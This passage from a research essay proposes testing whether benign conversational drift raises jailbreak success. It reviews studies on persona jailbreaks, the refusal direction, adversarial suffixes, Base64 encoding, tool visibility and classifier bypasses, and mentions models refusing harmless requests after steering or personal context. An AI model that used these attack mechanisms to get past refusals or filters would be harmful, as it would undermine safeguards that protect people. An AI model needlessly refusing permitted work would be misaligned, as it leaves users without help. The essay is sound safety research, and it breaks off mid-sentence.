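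The researchers found that they had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. They set τ so that a quarter of the answers recorded while building the axis fell below it. This threshold was also close to the default assistant's average position.

Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Both figures are relative to the success rate without capping, which was 65% to 89%, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best settings using these same jailbreaks, so the reduction would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

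The capping results are strong evidence that the axis has a causal role in persona jailbreaks, because the prompts were identical and only the activations changed. They are much weaker evidence about natural drift, because Lu and colleagues tested that only by replaying individual conversations with the same user messages. In these replays, the capped Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people, and the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show whether capping restores refusals that a harmless conversation has weakened.

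A minimum that works in English may also be wrong for other languages. Yoo and colleagues built separate axes in 30 other languages, and their similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 languages, Qwen's default answers fell below the English minimum. An English-based monitor would therefore flag an ordinary conversation in Swahili as drift, and capping would alter answers that needed no correction.

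### Ordinary conversation before an unsafe question

A more direct approach is to hold a long, harmless conversation and then ask something unsafe. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, did this with seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had conversations of more than 100 rounds, either in its default character or as one of eight fictional characters, such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others used questions that people had asked chatbots, for instance about recipes or travel.

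The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added questions from XSTest, a test set of unsafe questions and harmless ones that resemble them. At the start, the models answered more unsafe questions in character than they did without a role. As the conversations grew longer, their refusal rates on these questions rose toward those of the same models without a role. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 rounds.

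So a long, harmless conversation made these models safer, because they gradually lost the assigned character and returned to their default. This is evidence against the idea that length alone weakens refusal. The result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical questions keep models near the default, though even the interviews about the character led to more refusals. After the interviews, the models also refused more of the harmless questions, so some of the change was general caution rather than better recognition of harm.

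The experiment leaves out the conditions that matter most for benign drift. None of the conversations resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own consciousness, the two kinds of conversation that moved models furthest in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also asked the unsafe questions without a jailbreak. When a model starts out playing a vampire, almost any movement towards its default is likely to make it safer.

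Earlier help with unrelated tasks may affect refusal in a different way. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) compares how eight models answered cybersecurity requests after invented exchanges. Across 20 requests, the models complied in 67 of 160 cases after the assistant had refused earlier requests, 108 after it had accepted unrelated tasks and 123 after it had accepted related ones. Much of the gap between 67 and 108 probably comes from refusals making the models more cautious, because in the larger main test earlier refusals changed compliance more than earlier acceptances did, relative to asking directly. The study didn't measure drift, so it can't show whether the models' character changed.

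Personal information can make models more cautious too. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents 176 tasks, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Some prompts began with a few sentences about the user's job and hobbies, and others also included "I have a mental health condition." The description generally reduced harmful task completion and increased refusals. The mental health sentence often strengthened these effects slightly, but not reliably across models. The agents also became worse at harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on these fell from 59.5% without personal information to 50.7% with the description and 44.6% with the mental health sentence added.

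This added caution counts against a simple theory that any sign of vulnerability weakens refusal. But one sentence at the start of a task, unlike an evening of conversation about a death, gives the model no chance to drift. A short jailbreak prompt could also weaken or cancel the caution.

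## The argument from this record to benign drift

Researchers have studied harmless system prompts, inserted text and long conversations, but apparently not whether a jailbreak works better after an ordinary conversation than on its own. The case for running that experiment is therefore indirect. It has four premises:

1. Context changes whether a fixed harmful request succeeds.
2. Context does this partly by changing the model's internal state, not only by supplying harmful content.
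3. Harmless conversation changes the same internal state.
4. The change lasts until the harmful request arrives.

If all four are true, a harmless conversation could change how often a jailbreak succeeds, so benign drift is worth testing. They don't show that the conversation will make jailbreaks succeed more often. That would happen only if it also pushed the model towards compliance, and far enough to change its answers.

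The experiment would be useful even if the stronger claim were false. Most published success rates were measured with little or no earlier context, while people often make requests in the middle of a conversation. If harmless conversation weakens or strengthens refusal, those rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Attacks are selected because they work

Prefilling gives the clearest evidence that context changes jailbreak success, because the plain requests had as many tries as the attack. But researchers study prefills, roles and optimised strings because they weaken refusal, so these contexts are a poor sample of text in general. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), for instance, covers 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and published research. This sample suits the study of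 skilled attackers, but it can't show how often arbitrary text has an effect.

Even among deliberate attacks, most do little. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models of three to eight billion parameters:

| Model | Median attack method | Best attack method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% |
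| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | over 60% |

The best method succeeded more than three times as often as the median one on every model. Human attackers often fail too. In the contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* analyses, the main families of techniques succeeded in only 9.4% to 17.2% of dialogues.

If most text written to weaken refusal has little effect, text written for other reasons should usually have even less, which is a good reason to expect a small effect from harmless conversation. This doesn't refute the first premise, though, because some contexts change refusal even though nobody selected them for that effect. The personality prompts that Park and colleagues used came from earlier research on giving language models personalities, yet some of them greatly changed how often an attack succeeded.

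Tools are another example. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks in several settings. In one, the model simply replied in conversation. In another, a system prompt described it as an agent but offered no tools. In a third, the model could see descriptions of tools but had instructions to reply in ordinary prose. In the last, it had instructions to use them. These are the refusal rates for four of the models, in per cent:

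| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Tool use requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Making the tools visible lowered refusal rates on all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, while the agent prompt alone had no consistent effect. Many commercial products include tool descriptions, so this is a more realistic change of context than an optimised string. However, the visible tools included the ones needed for the harmful task, so they were related to the request. The researchers also used a language model to judge the conversational replies but a program that looked for tool calls in the other settings, so some of the difference in refusal rates may come from the scoring method.

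### The refusal direction

Text can affect an answer by containing useful material. For example, a prefill that includes the first steps of a harmful procedure makes the remaining steps easier to write. This is not enough for the second premise, which requires the text to change how the model processes the same request.

The best evidence for such a change comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a model and recorded its activations at the markers that follow the request. At each layer and marker, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

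r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

They then picked the single r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. Let u be r scaled to length 1, and let x be the activations for any token. To remove the direction, they applied

x ← x − (x · u)u

at every layer and token, which leaves x with no component along u. To strengthen it, they added r to x at one layer.

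"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the effect of removing or adding one direction in the internal activations of 13 open chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. With it added, they refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The prompts were the same with and without each change, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

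Arditi and colleagues also tested whether context acts on this direction. They sent 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat, each once with no suffix, once with an adversarial suffix, and once with a random suffix of the same length. The activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction after a random suffix, but after the adversarial suffix they looked much like those for harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. The second premise predicts this result, since the suffix added no harmful content, but the test covered only one adversarial suffix and one small model.

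An ordinary formatting instruction can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused in open form. For those questions, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.04 in multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. The instruction to answer with a letter, not the answer options, caused most of the change.

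When the researchers disabled ten attention heads that help produce the letter, the probability of a refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports a modest causal link, though the results for Qwen3-8B were much weaker. Choosing a letter is also less harmful than writing out a method, so the refusal signal may be lower partly because the request is milder.

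Later research complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them has similar effects, and the analysis suggests that they share a core. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that separates a harmfulness direction, found at the request, from a refusal direction, found at the markers that follow the request.

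When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still read from the model's activations whether a request was harmful, but the harm signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. As with role-play, the context seems to weaken the link between the harm signal and refusal.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why refusal depends on context by proposing two ways in which safety training fails.

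The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If the prompt forbids the usual words of a refusal, the model can't both obey and refuse in its normal way. The effect depends on the specific instruction. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 fulfilled none of the harmful requests. When they replaced a required agreeable opening with a simple greeting, GPT-4 also stopped giving the harmful answers they had seen.

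The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns general skills from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand and answer some kinds of prompt that it never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English.

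Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks, which succeeded on all 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. This shows that the ideas helped find weaknesses in the models of 2023. It is weaker evidence that the ideas correctly explain each success, because an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't intend.

Mismatched generalisation gives the clearer reason to suspect benign drift. If safety training consists mostly of harmful requests at the start of a conversation, a model may have had little training in refusing after a long conversation about grief or philosophy. Wei and colleagues list a long run of unrelated requests among the inputs that safety training may not cover. Park and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the effect of their system prompts, which may have moved models away from the conditions in which they learned to refuse. Competing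 objectives could also contribute, if a warm conversation makes a model more likely to help and less likely to refuse.

Neither idea predicts how large the effect should be. Developers can also reduce the mismatch by training on longer and more varied conversations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists separately may succeed together because the combination is further from what the model was trained on. A harmless conversation followed by a known jailbreak could be such a combination.

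### Different attacks may work in different ways

If each jailbreak depends on different features of the activations, a conversation could change some of them without making any particular attack more effective. The second premise does not yet account for this, because it is worded as if "internal state" were one thing.

Kirch and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. Probes trained on all the attack methods were right at least 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. For each of the ten most successful methods, the researchers then trained a probe without that method and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 79% (guessing would give 50%). Only Ministral-8B stayed above 70%, and on Qwen2.5-7B the probes did no better than chance.

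The features that the probes found often differed between attacks, but they still affected compliance. When Kirch and colleagues pushed activations towards the pattern that a non-linear probe associated with success, the five models' average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) suggests the opposite. It derives a direction for each type of jailbreak and reports cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Steering against the direction for one type also blocked attacks of other types, including optimised strings. These results are compatible with those of Kirch and colleagues if attacks share a component but also have large components of their own. Probe accuracy can also exaggerate the difference between attacks, because a probe's threshold between success and failure can be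 wrong for a new attack even when the underlying direction is still informative. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes failed to find.

Models can also behave alike for different internal reasons. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways to make them comply with harmful requests. All the versions scored close to the maximum for harmfulness. But the Qwen version trained by reinforcement learning still classified the requests as policy violations, and asking it to reflect on safety first lowered its harm score from 5.0 to 1.0 on a five-point scale. The score of the Qwen version trained on examples of harmful answers fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. On Llama, both versions improved about equally, so the difference doesn't hold for every model. Changing a model's weights also may not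 affect it in the same way as changing its context.

The record supports only a weaker form of the second premise. Context changes internal states that affect refusal, but these probably don't include one that every jailbreak relies on. If benign drift has an effect, it may help one attack and not another.

### Harmless conversation can strengthen refusal

Ordinary conversations change a model's activations. Lu and colleagues found that therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three of their models away from the default along the Assistant Axis. What a model writes changes too. In Ko and Geiping's debates between language models, the score for agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 near the end, while the score for rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06, even though nobody told the models to become more agreeable. However, agreeing with someone about a controversial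 topic is very different from helping them make a weapon.

The third premise, that harmless conversation changes the same state that matters for jailbreaks, is harder to establish. The Assistant Axis comes from comparing the default assistant with other characters, while the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Lowering a model's position on the axis therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the refusal direction. The experiments with activation capping connect the axis to compliance, but only for jailbreaks that give the model a persona.

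*ALTSTEER* (2026) includes a more direct measurement, from a safety method with a gate that opens when a model's activations show a refusal signal. The gate opened 93.0% of the time when a harmful request came first in the conversation, and 89.5% of the time when the request followed a harmless question on a related subject and the model's answer. So a single harmless exchange left the signal mostly intact. However, a gate that is either open or shut can miss smaller changes, and one exchange is much shorter than the conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw drift.

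Even if harmless context affects the relevant state, it may make the model more likely to refuse. Long conversations about ordinary subjects made models playing fictional characters safer, and the effects of the personality prompts nearly cancelled out. A system prompt can even restore some refusals in a model that can no longer use the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B's weights to prevent it from using that direction. The edited model fulfilled 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with the prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B's default prompt is minimal and made little difference to that model, with rates of 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. But further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts can't fully explain the difference between the two model families.

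This is a serious objection to the claim that harmless conversation generally raises jailbreak success, because the evidence so far gives no reason to expect an increase on average. It is a much weaker objection to testing, because an average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. An attacker could try several harmless openings and keep whichever works best. For someone who just happens to be in a long conversation, what matters is the average for that kind of conversation.

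### The next message may undo the drift

In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the latest message predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis well. A harmful request usually changes the subject, so that request alone may be enough to return the model to its default assistant persona.

*Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example of a quick recovery. Llama-3.1-8B had to keep to a word limit and other constraints while the user added conflicting requests about style. It exceeded the limit in the second and third turns, then complied again as soon as it was reminded of the original constraints in the fourth. However, the reminder repeated the exact rules the model had stopped following, and a harmful request normally contains no reminder to be safe. The example is also a single illustrative conversation about a harmless task.

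The best reply to this objection is that a model's activations don't have to last from one moment to the next the way a person's mood does. The earlier conversation stays in the context, and the model can use all of it when it computes each new token. The fourth premise therefore requires only that the earlier text still affect the activations when the model starts to answer the harmful request. A model could look normal while answering a question about a spreadsheet and still respond differently to a later request because of text that came before the spreadsheet question.

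Experiments on adversarial conversations show that earlier messages can affect whether a model complies. Compliance changed when Li, Zhang and colleagues edited the history and kept the final request the same. The long conversations that Salmani and Lewis simulated also suggest that the latest message isn't the only influence. But the conversations in both studies contained a harmful aim that a model can infer and continue, whereas a conversation about grief has no such aim.

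Lu and colleagues' two-turn test began with a harmless question, but the assigned role stayed in place throughout, so the test can't show that drift persists after its cause is gone. That premise has the least direct support of the four.

### A small effect can be large beside an attack

If harmless conversation does weaken refusal a little, a test with plain harmful requests might find no effect while a test with a jailbreak finds a large increase in compliance. This difference follows from the arithmetic of odds.

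If p is the chance of success, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Doubling the odds gives 0.5, and the new chance is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Doubling them gives 2 to 99, or a chance of just under 2%. In logarithms, the effect is the same addition in both cases:

log [p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = log [p ÷ (1 − p)] + log 2.

| Success rate before | After doubling the odds | Increase in points |
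|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

For 100 requests without an attack, expected successes would rise from one to two, which is easy to mistake for chance. With an attack that succeeds 20% of the time, they would rise from 20 to 33. An attack that already succeeds nearly every time leaves little room for an increase. This could explain how a system prompt can strongly affect some attacks without making any plain request succeed.

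Log-odds are a reasonable scale for refusal. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing that treats the log-odds of an attack's success as the language model's susceptibility minus the request's difficulty. Across 79 language models from many companies, the Rasch model predicted overall attack success from five prompts with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. This supports using log-odds to compare language models, but Helm and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of context changes also add on this scale.

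There is evidence that the effects of different prompt features sometimes don't combine by simply multiplying the odds of harmful help. In the experiment that separated the parts of role-play prompts, adding a professional role to a plain request raised the rate of harmful help from 13.9% to 17.7%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same multiplier would have raised the rate for a prompt with a fictional scene from 19.3% to about 24%, but the actual rate was 50.5%. The role and the scene together therefore had a much larger effect than their separate effects predict. Other combinations may have a smaller effect than predicted.

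The example also assumes that every request has the same 20% chance of success. If one request in five always succeeded and the others never did, the overall rate would still be 20%, but doubling each request's odds would not change it. An increase to 33% is therefore close to the most that doubling the odds could produce from an overall rate of 20%.

In *ALTSTEER*, the rate at which the gate failed to open rose from 7.0% to 10.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6, so the choice of scale can affect how the result is interpreted. If the odds of compliance rose by a similar factor, the change would be almost impossible to see with plain requests but fairly important with a moderately successful attack. However, a missing refusal signal isn't the same as compliance, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effect on compliance.

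### From small open models to commercial services

Most of the evidence about internal states comes from models that anyone can download, because researchers need access to the activations. Many of these models are small or old. Kirch and colleagues used models with at most eight billion parameters. The largest model Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024 or earlier, and they warn that their results may not apply to larger or commercial models. The tool experiments included newer models such as Gemma 4. The effect went in the same direction in all eight models, but its size varied enormously.

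Helm and colleagues found that a model's responses to harmless prompts predicted its susceptibility to jailbreaks about as well as its responses to a typical category of harmful prompts did. Their results extend to commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the link between behaviour on harmless text and refusal isn't limited to small open models. But they compared different models, which doesn't show that a change in one model's behaviour during a conversation would predict a change in its refusals.

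Commercial services also have filters that can block a harmful answer even when the model would give it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic trained with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as the model generates it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, or make the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier couldn't interpret it without the question. But such attacks also made the model perform worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The researchers replaced the separate classifiers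 with one that reads the answer together with the conversation.

The final system has two stages. A probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. This takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced those activations. When the probe's score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a second language model checks the exchange and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original version.

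Human testers then tried to find jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, so luck could account for part of the improvement. None of the testers' attacks answered all eight questions at that level of detail, but experts working outside the bounty programme found attacks that did so on an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

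These filters make the results from open models a poor guide to what an attacker can get from a protected service. If a conversation made Claude less likely to refuse a question about nerve agents, the filter might still block the answer. But the tests covered only those four kinds of weapon, so they can't show how well filters would stop harmful answers about fraud, harassment or self-harm. The model's own refusal matters much more for subjects that no filter covers.

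Drift may also affect filters. The first stage is a probe that reads the protected model's activations, which harmless conversation can change. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the probe on exchanges in which testers sought harmful information. They cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Those results don't show whether the probe would detect a harmful request equally well after a long, harmless conversation.

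## How to test whether benign drift raises jailbreak success

To test benign drift, researchers would keep a harmful request and an attack fixed and change only the conversation before them. Park and colleagues used this design with system prompts. Conversations are harder to compare than system prompts because they can differ in length, subject and tone as well as in how far they move the model from its default character.

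### The two-factor design

The first factor is the conversation, which either causes drift or is neutral and equally long. The second is the request, which the researchers send either bare or with a fixed, already published attack. Every request goes through all four combinations:

| | Bare request | Same request with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | How often the model complies after ordinary talk | How often the attack works after ordinary talk |
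| Drift conversation | Whether drift alone weakens refusal | Whether drift makes the attack more effective |

The main comparison, in the right-hand column, is the attack's success rate after a drift conversation minus its rate after a neutral one. If drift raises the success rate by more percentage points with the attack than with bare requests, that doesn't prove that drift and the attack reinforce each other, because the same proportional increase in the odds adds more percentage points to a 20% success rate than to a 1% rate.

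The researchers should also send each request with no conversation before it. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a long conversation of any kind changes the success rate.

Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B are good candidates for this test because Lu and colleagues have already built an Assistant Axis for each and found which conversations move each model along it. The harmful requests can come from AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (400, or about 300 without those about copyright) and JailbreakBench (100). AdvBench contains near-duplicates, so it provides less evidence than its size suggests.

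The attack has to be a fixed text. An attack like Crescendo writes new messages in response to the model's replies, so it would differ between the two conversations. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also warns that a multi-turn attack may succeed more often just because it has a larger search budget. Collecting one answer per request in each condition avoids this problem. If the researchers want several tries, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends setting the number beforehand.

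Published attacks have usually been tested without an earlier conversation, and some may have been found by a search that kept only the strings that worked in that setting. Adding any conversation before them could therefore make them less effective. For this reason, the test should compare drift mainly with neutral conversation, not with the attack's published success rate. It would also be useful to test a second kind of attack, since drift may make one kind more successful but not another.

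### Matching the conversations

The person whose mother has died talks about her death and their loneliness in the drift conversation, and asks for help editing a eulogy and organising the funeral in the neutral one. The subject is the same, but editing and practical tasks tend to keep models near their default. A coding conversation would be a worse control because its subject would differ too, and it could make a later request for malicious software seem relevant.

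*SafeDream* (2026) describes a similar matching method for jailbreak detection. For each attack conversation, GPT-4o wrote a harmless one on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Three classifiers checked every turn, and the researchers regenerated any conversation with a flagged turn. The same screening could keep harmful hints out of both conversations in this test. But classifiers can miss a hint that builds up over several turns, so people should also read a sample.

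Conversations with the same number of turns can differ in length. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's earlier replies affect its later performance on tasks such as coding and mathematics. They replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", written either once or enough times to match the original word count. Writing it once improved scores by 0.069 on a 0-to-1 scale, and repeating it improved them by 0.068, so the shorter history doesn't explain the improvement. But matching word counts still left substantial differences in token counts for Qwen3-14B, so a drift experiment should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer.

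The same method could show where a drift effect comes from. In the main experiment, the model should write its own replies, which may contribute to the effect. Replaying the user's messages with neutral replies in place of the model's own would show whether the user's messages alone are enough to cause it.

*DailySafe* (2026) made even smaller edits, changing one earlier user message and keeping the final request and all the assistant's replies the same. In one case, a garage had a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Across 60 such cases, GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message made the plan risky and 85.0% when it didn't. These edits changed facts that the answer depended on, but a test of drift needs edits that make a message more or less personal without changing anything relevant to the harmful request.

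Conversations written by language models may also be tidier than real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that short, clean synthetic conversations made a jailbreak detector look better than it did on real conversations of matched length. At least some of the drift and neutral conversations should therefore come from real chat logs.

### Confirming drift and varying the gap

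Equal success rates count against the hypothesis only if the drift conversation moved the model away from its default. The researchers can check this by projecting the activations for the model's last reply in each conversation onto the Assistant Axis and comparing the results. They can also ask the model a harmless question about its identity in a copy of the conversation, which keeps the question out of the actual test. Measuring again at the start of the answer to the harmful request would show whether the request itself had brought the model back to its default.

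The main analysis should include every drift conversation, even those that failed to cause drift. Models that drift easily on a subject may also comply more easily on it, so keeping only the conversations that caused drift would make the drift and control groups less comparable.

To find out how long an effect lasts, the researchers can put zero, two or ten ordinary turns between the drift and the request, but they need to add the same turns to the neutral conversation. An effect that disappears after two turns would matter little to someone who changes the subject before asking for anything harmful. Li, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.005) between the effect of changing an earlier reply and that reply's distance from the final message, so researchers running this test shouldn't assume that the influence of earlier text fades steadily.

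Another condition would return the model to its default character before the request. After the drift conversation, the user asks practical questions until the model's position on the axis is back in the range seen in neutral conversations, then sends the request. The comparison is a drift conversation that continues for just as long. If success stays high even though the position is back to normal, the earlier text must be affecting the answer in a way the axis doesn't capture.

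### Testing whether drift carries the effect

A drift conversation could raise jailbreak success without the drift being the cause. An emotional conversation might make a model more agreeable regardless of its position on the axis. A mediation test measures how much of the conversation's effect is due to the drift. The researchers would undo the drift with activation capping and check whether jailbreak success falls.

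When Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with capping, they kept the user's messages the same but let the model write new replies. A mediation test should keep the replies fixed too, so that only the activations differ.

Capping may weaken an attack even when there is no drift to undo, so the researchers have to apply it after neutral conversations as well. These invented success rates show why:

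| | After neutral conversation | After drift conversation | Effect of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capping | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Capping, if drift carries most of the effect | 19% | 21% | 2 points |
| Capping, if drift carries none of it | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Capping lowers success after a drift conversation by about the same amount in both cases. The neutral column is the only evidence that, in the last row, capping weakened the attack in general without changing the effect of the conversation.

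Moving the activations equally far in a random direction would check that the result isn't just due to disturbing the model. The researchers could also do the reverse and, after a neutral conversation, push the activations as far from the default as the drift conversation moved them. If drift is sufficient on its own, jailbreaks should then succeed more often.

Some interventions are too broad for this purpose. Li, Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B's activations at the final user message with those from a different version of the history. They regard this as a limited causal test rather than a mediation test. Replacing all the activations at a layer also transfers every other difference between the two histories, whereas capping changes the activations along only one direction.

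### Judging answers after a long conversation

A drifted model may sound warmer or more personal, and a judge could mistake the change in tone for a change in content. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), researchers added text that changed only the tone of an answer. Most judges were unaffected by most additions, but some changed their verdicts. The researchers also showed judges the same answer twice to measure how inconsistent their verdicts were, and counted an effect of tone only if it exceeded that inconsistency.

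A small difference in the judge's error rates between neutral and drift conversations could look like an effect of drift. Suppose the true success rate is 20% after both kinds of conversation, and the judge recognises 90% of successes. If it also counts 5% of failures as successes after neutral conversations and 15% after drift conversations, the reported success rates are 22% and 30%.

Hiding the earlier turns from the judge removes one source of bias. In *ADVERSA*, the judges saw only the harmful aim and the current answer. A judge that reads the whole conversation may also score whether the user attempted a jailbreak instead of whether the model complied. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* that some datasets count attempts as jailbreaks, while others require the model to comply.

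However, *Jagged Judges* (2026) instructs judges to read the whole conversation, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. This matters most in escalation, where the answer can depend on earlier harmful turns. In a test of benign drift, the earlier turns are harmless, so judges should usually need only the plain request and the answer. People can check the few answers that refer to earlier turns.

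Hiding the conversation may make little difference to some judges, since *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant context barely affected most of the judges tested. But *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven models monitoring AI agents lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the others held steady or improved. Accuracy on short transcripts didn't predict which models would fail on long ones, so each judge that reads the conversation needs its own test on full-length conversations.

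A judge's errors cancel in a comparison only if they are equally common on both sides, as Kaplan points out. To check this, people should label a random sample of answers from every condition without knowing which condition each came from. The sample should include answers the judge rejected, or it can't reveal successes the judge missed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited a judge separately on answers that an AI agent gave with and without stored memories. The judge found at least 95% of the unsafe cases, but only 50% to 69% of the cases it flagged were unsafe.

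More answers won't necessarily average out these mistakes. As *ATTCK-R* (2026) acknowledges, a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others with a similar structure.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the attack succeeds 20% of the time after neutral conversations and the researchers want to detect a rise to 30%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. If each arm has its own requests and each request gets one answer, the number needed per arm is

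n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives 294. Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 independent trials per arm.

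It would be a mistake to reach 290 by asking 29 requests ten times each. If a model firmly refuses one request, nine more refusals of it reveal little about the other requests. Let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between requests. Then K answers to each of n requests are worth only

nK ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, the 290 answers are worth about 53. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, they are worth 29.

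Using the same requests in both arms helps, because their differences in difficulty partly cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this paired comparison:

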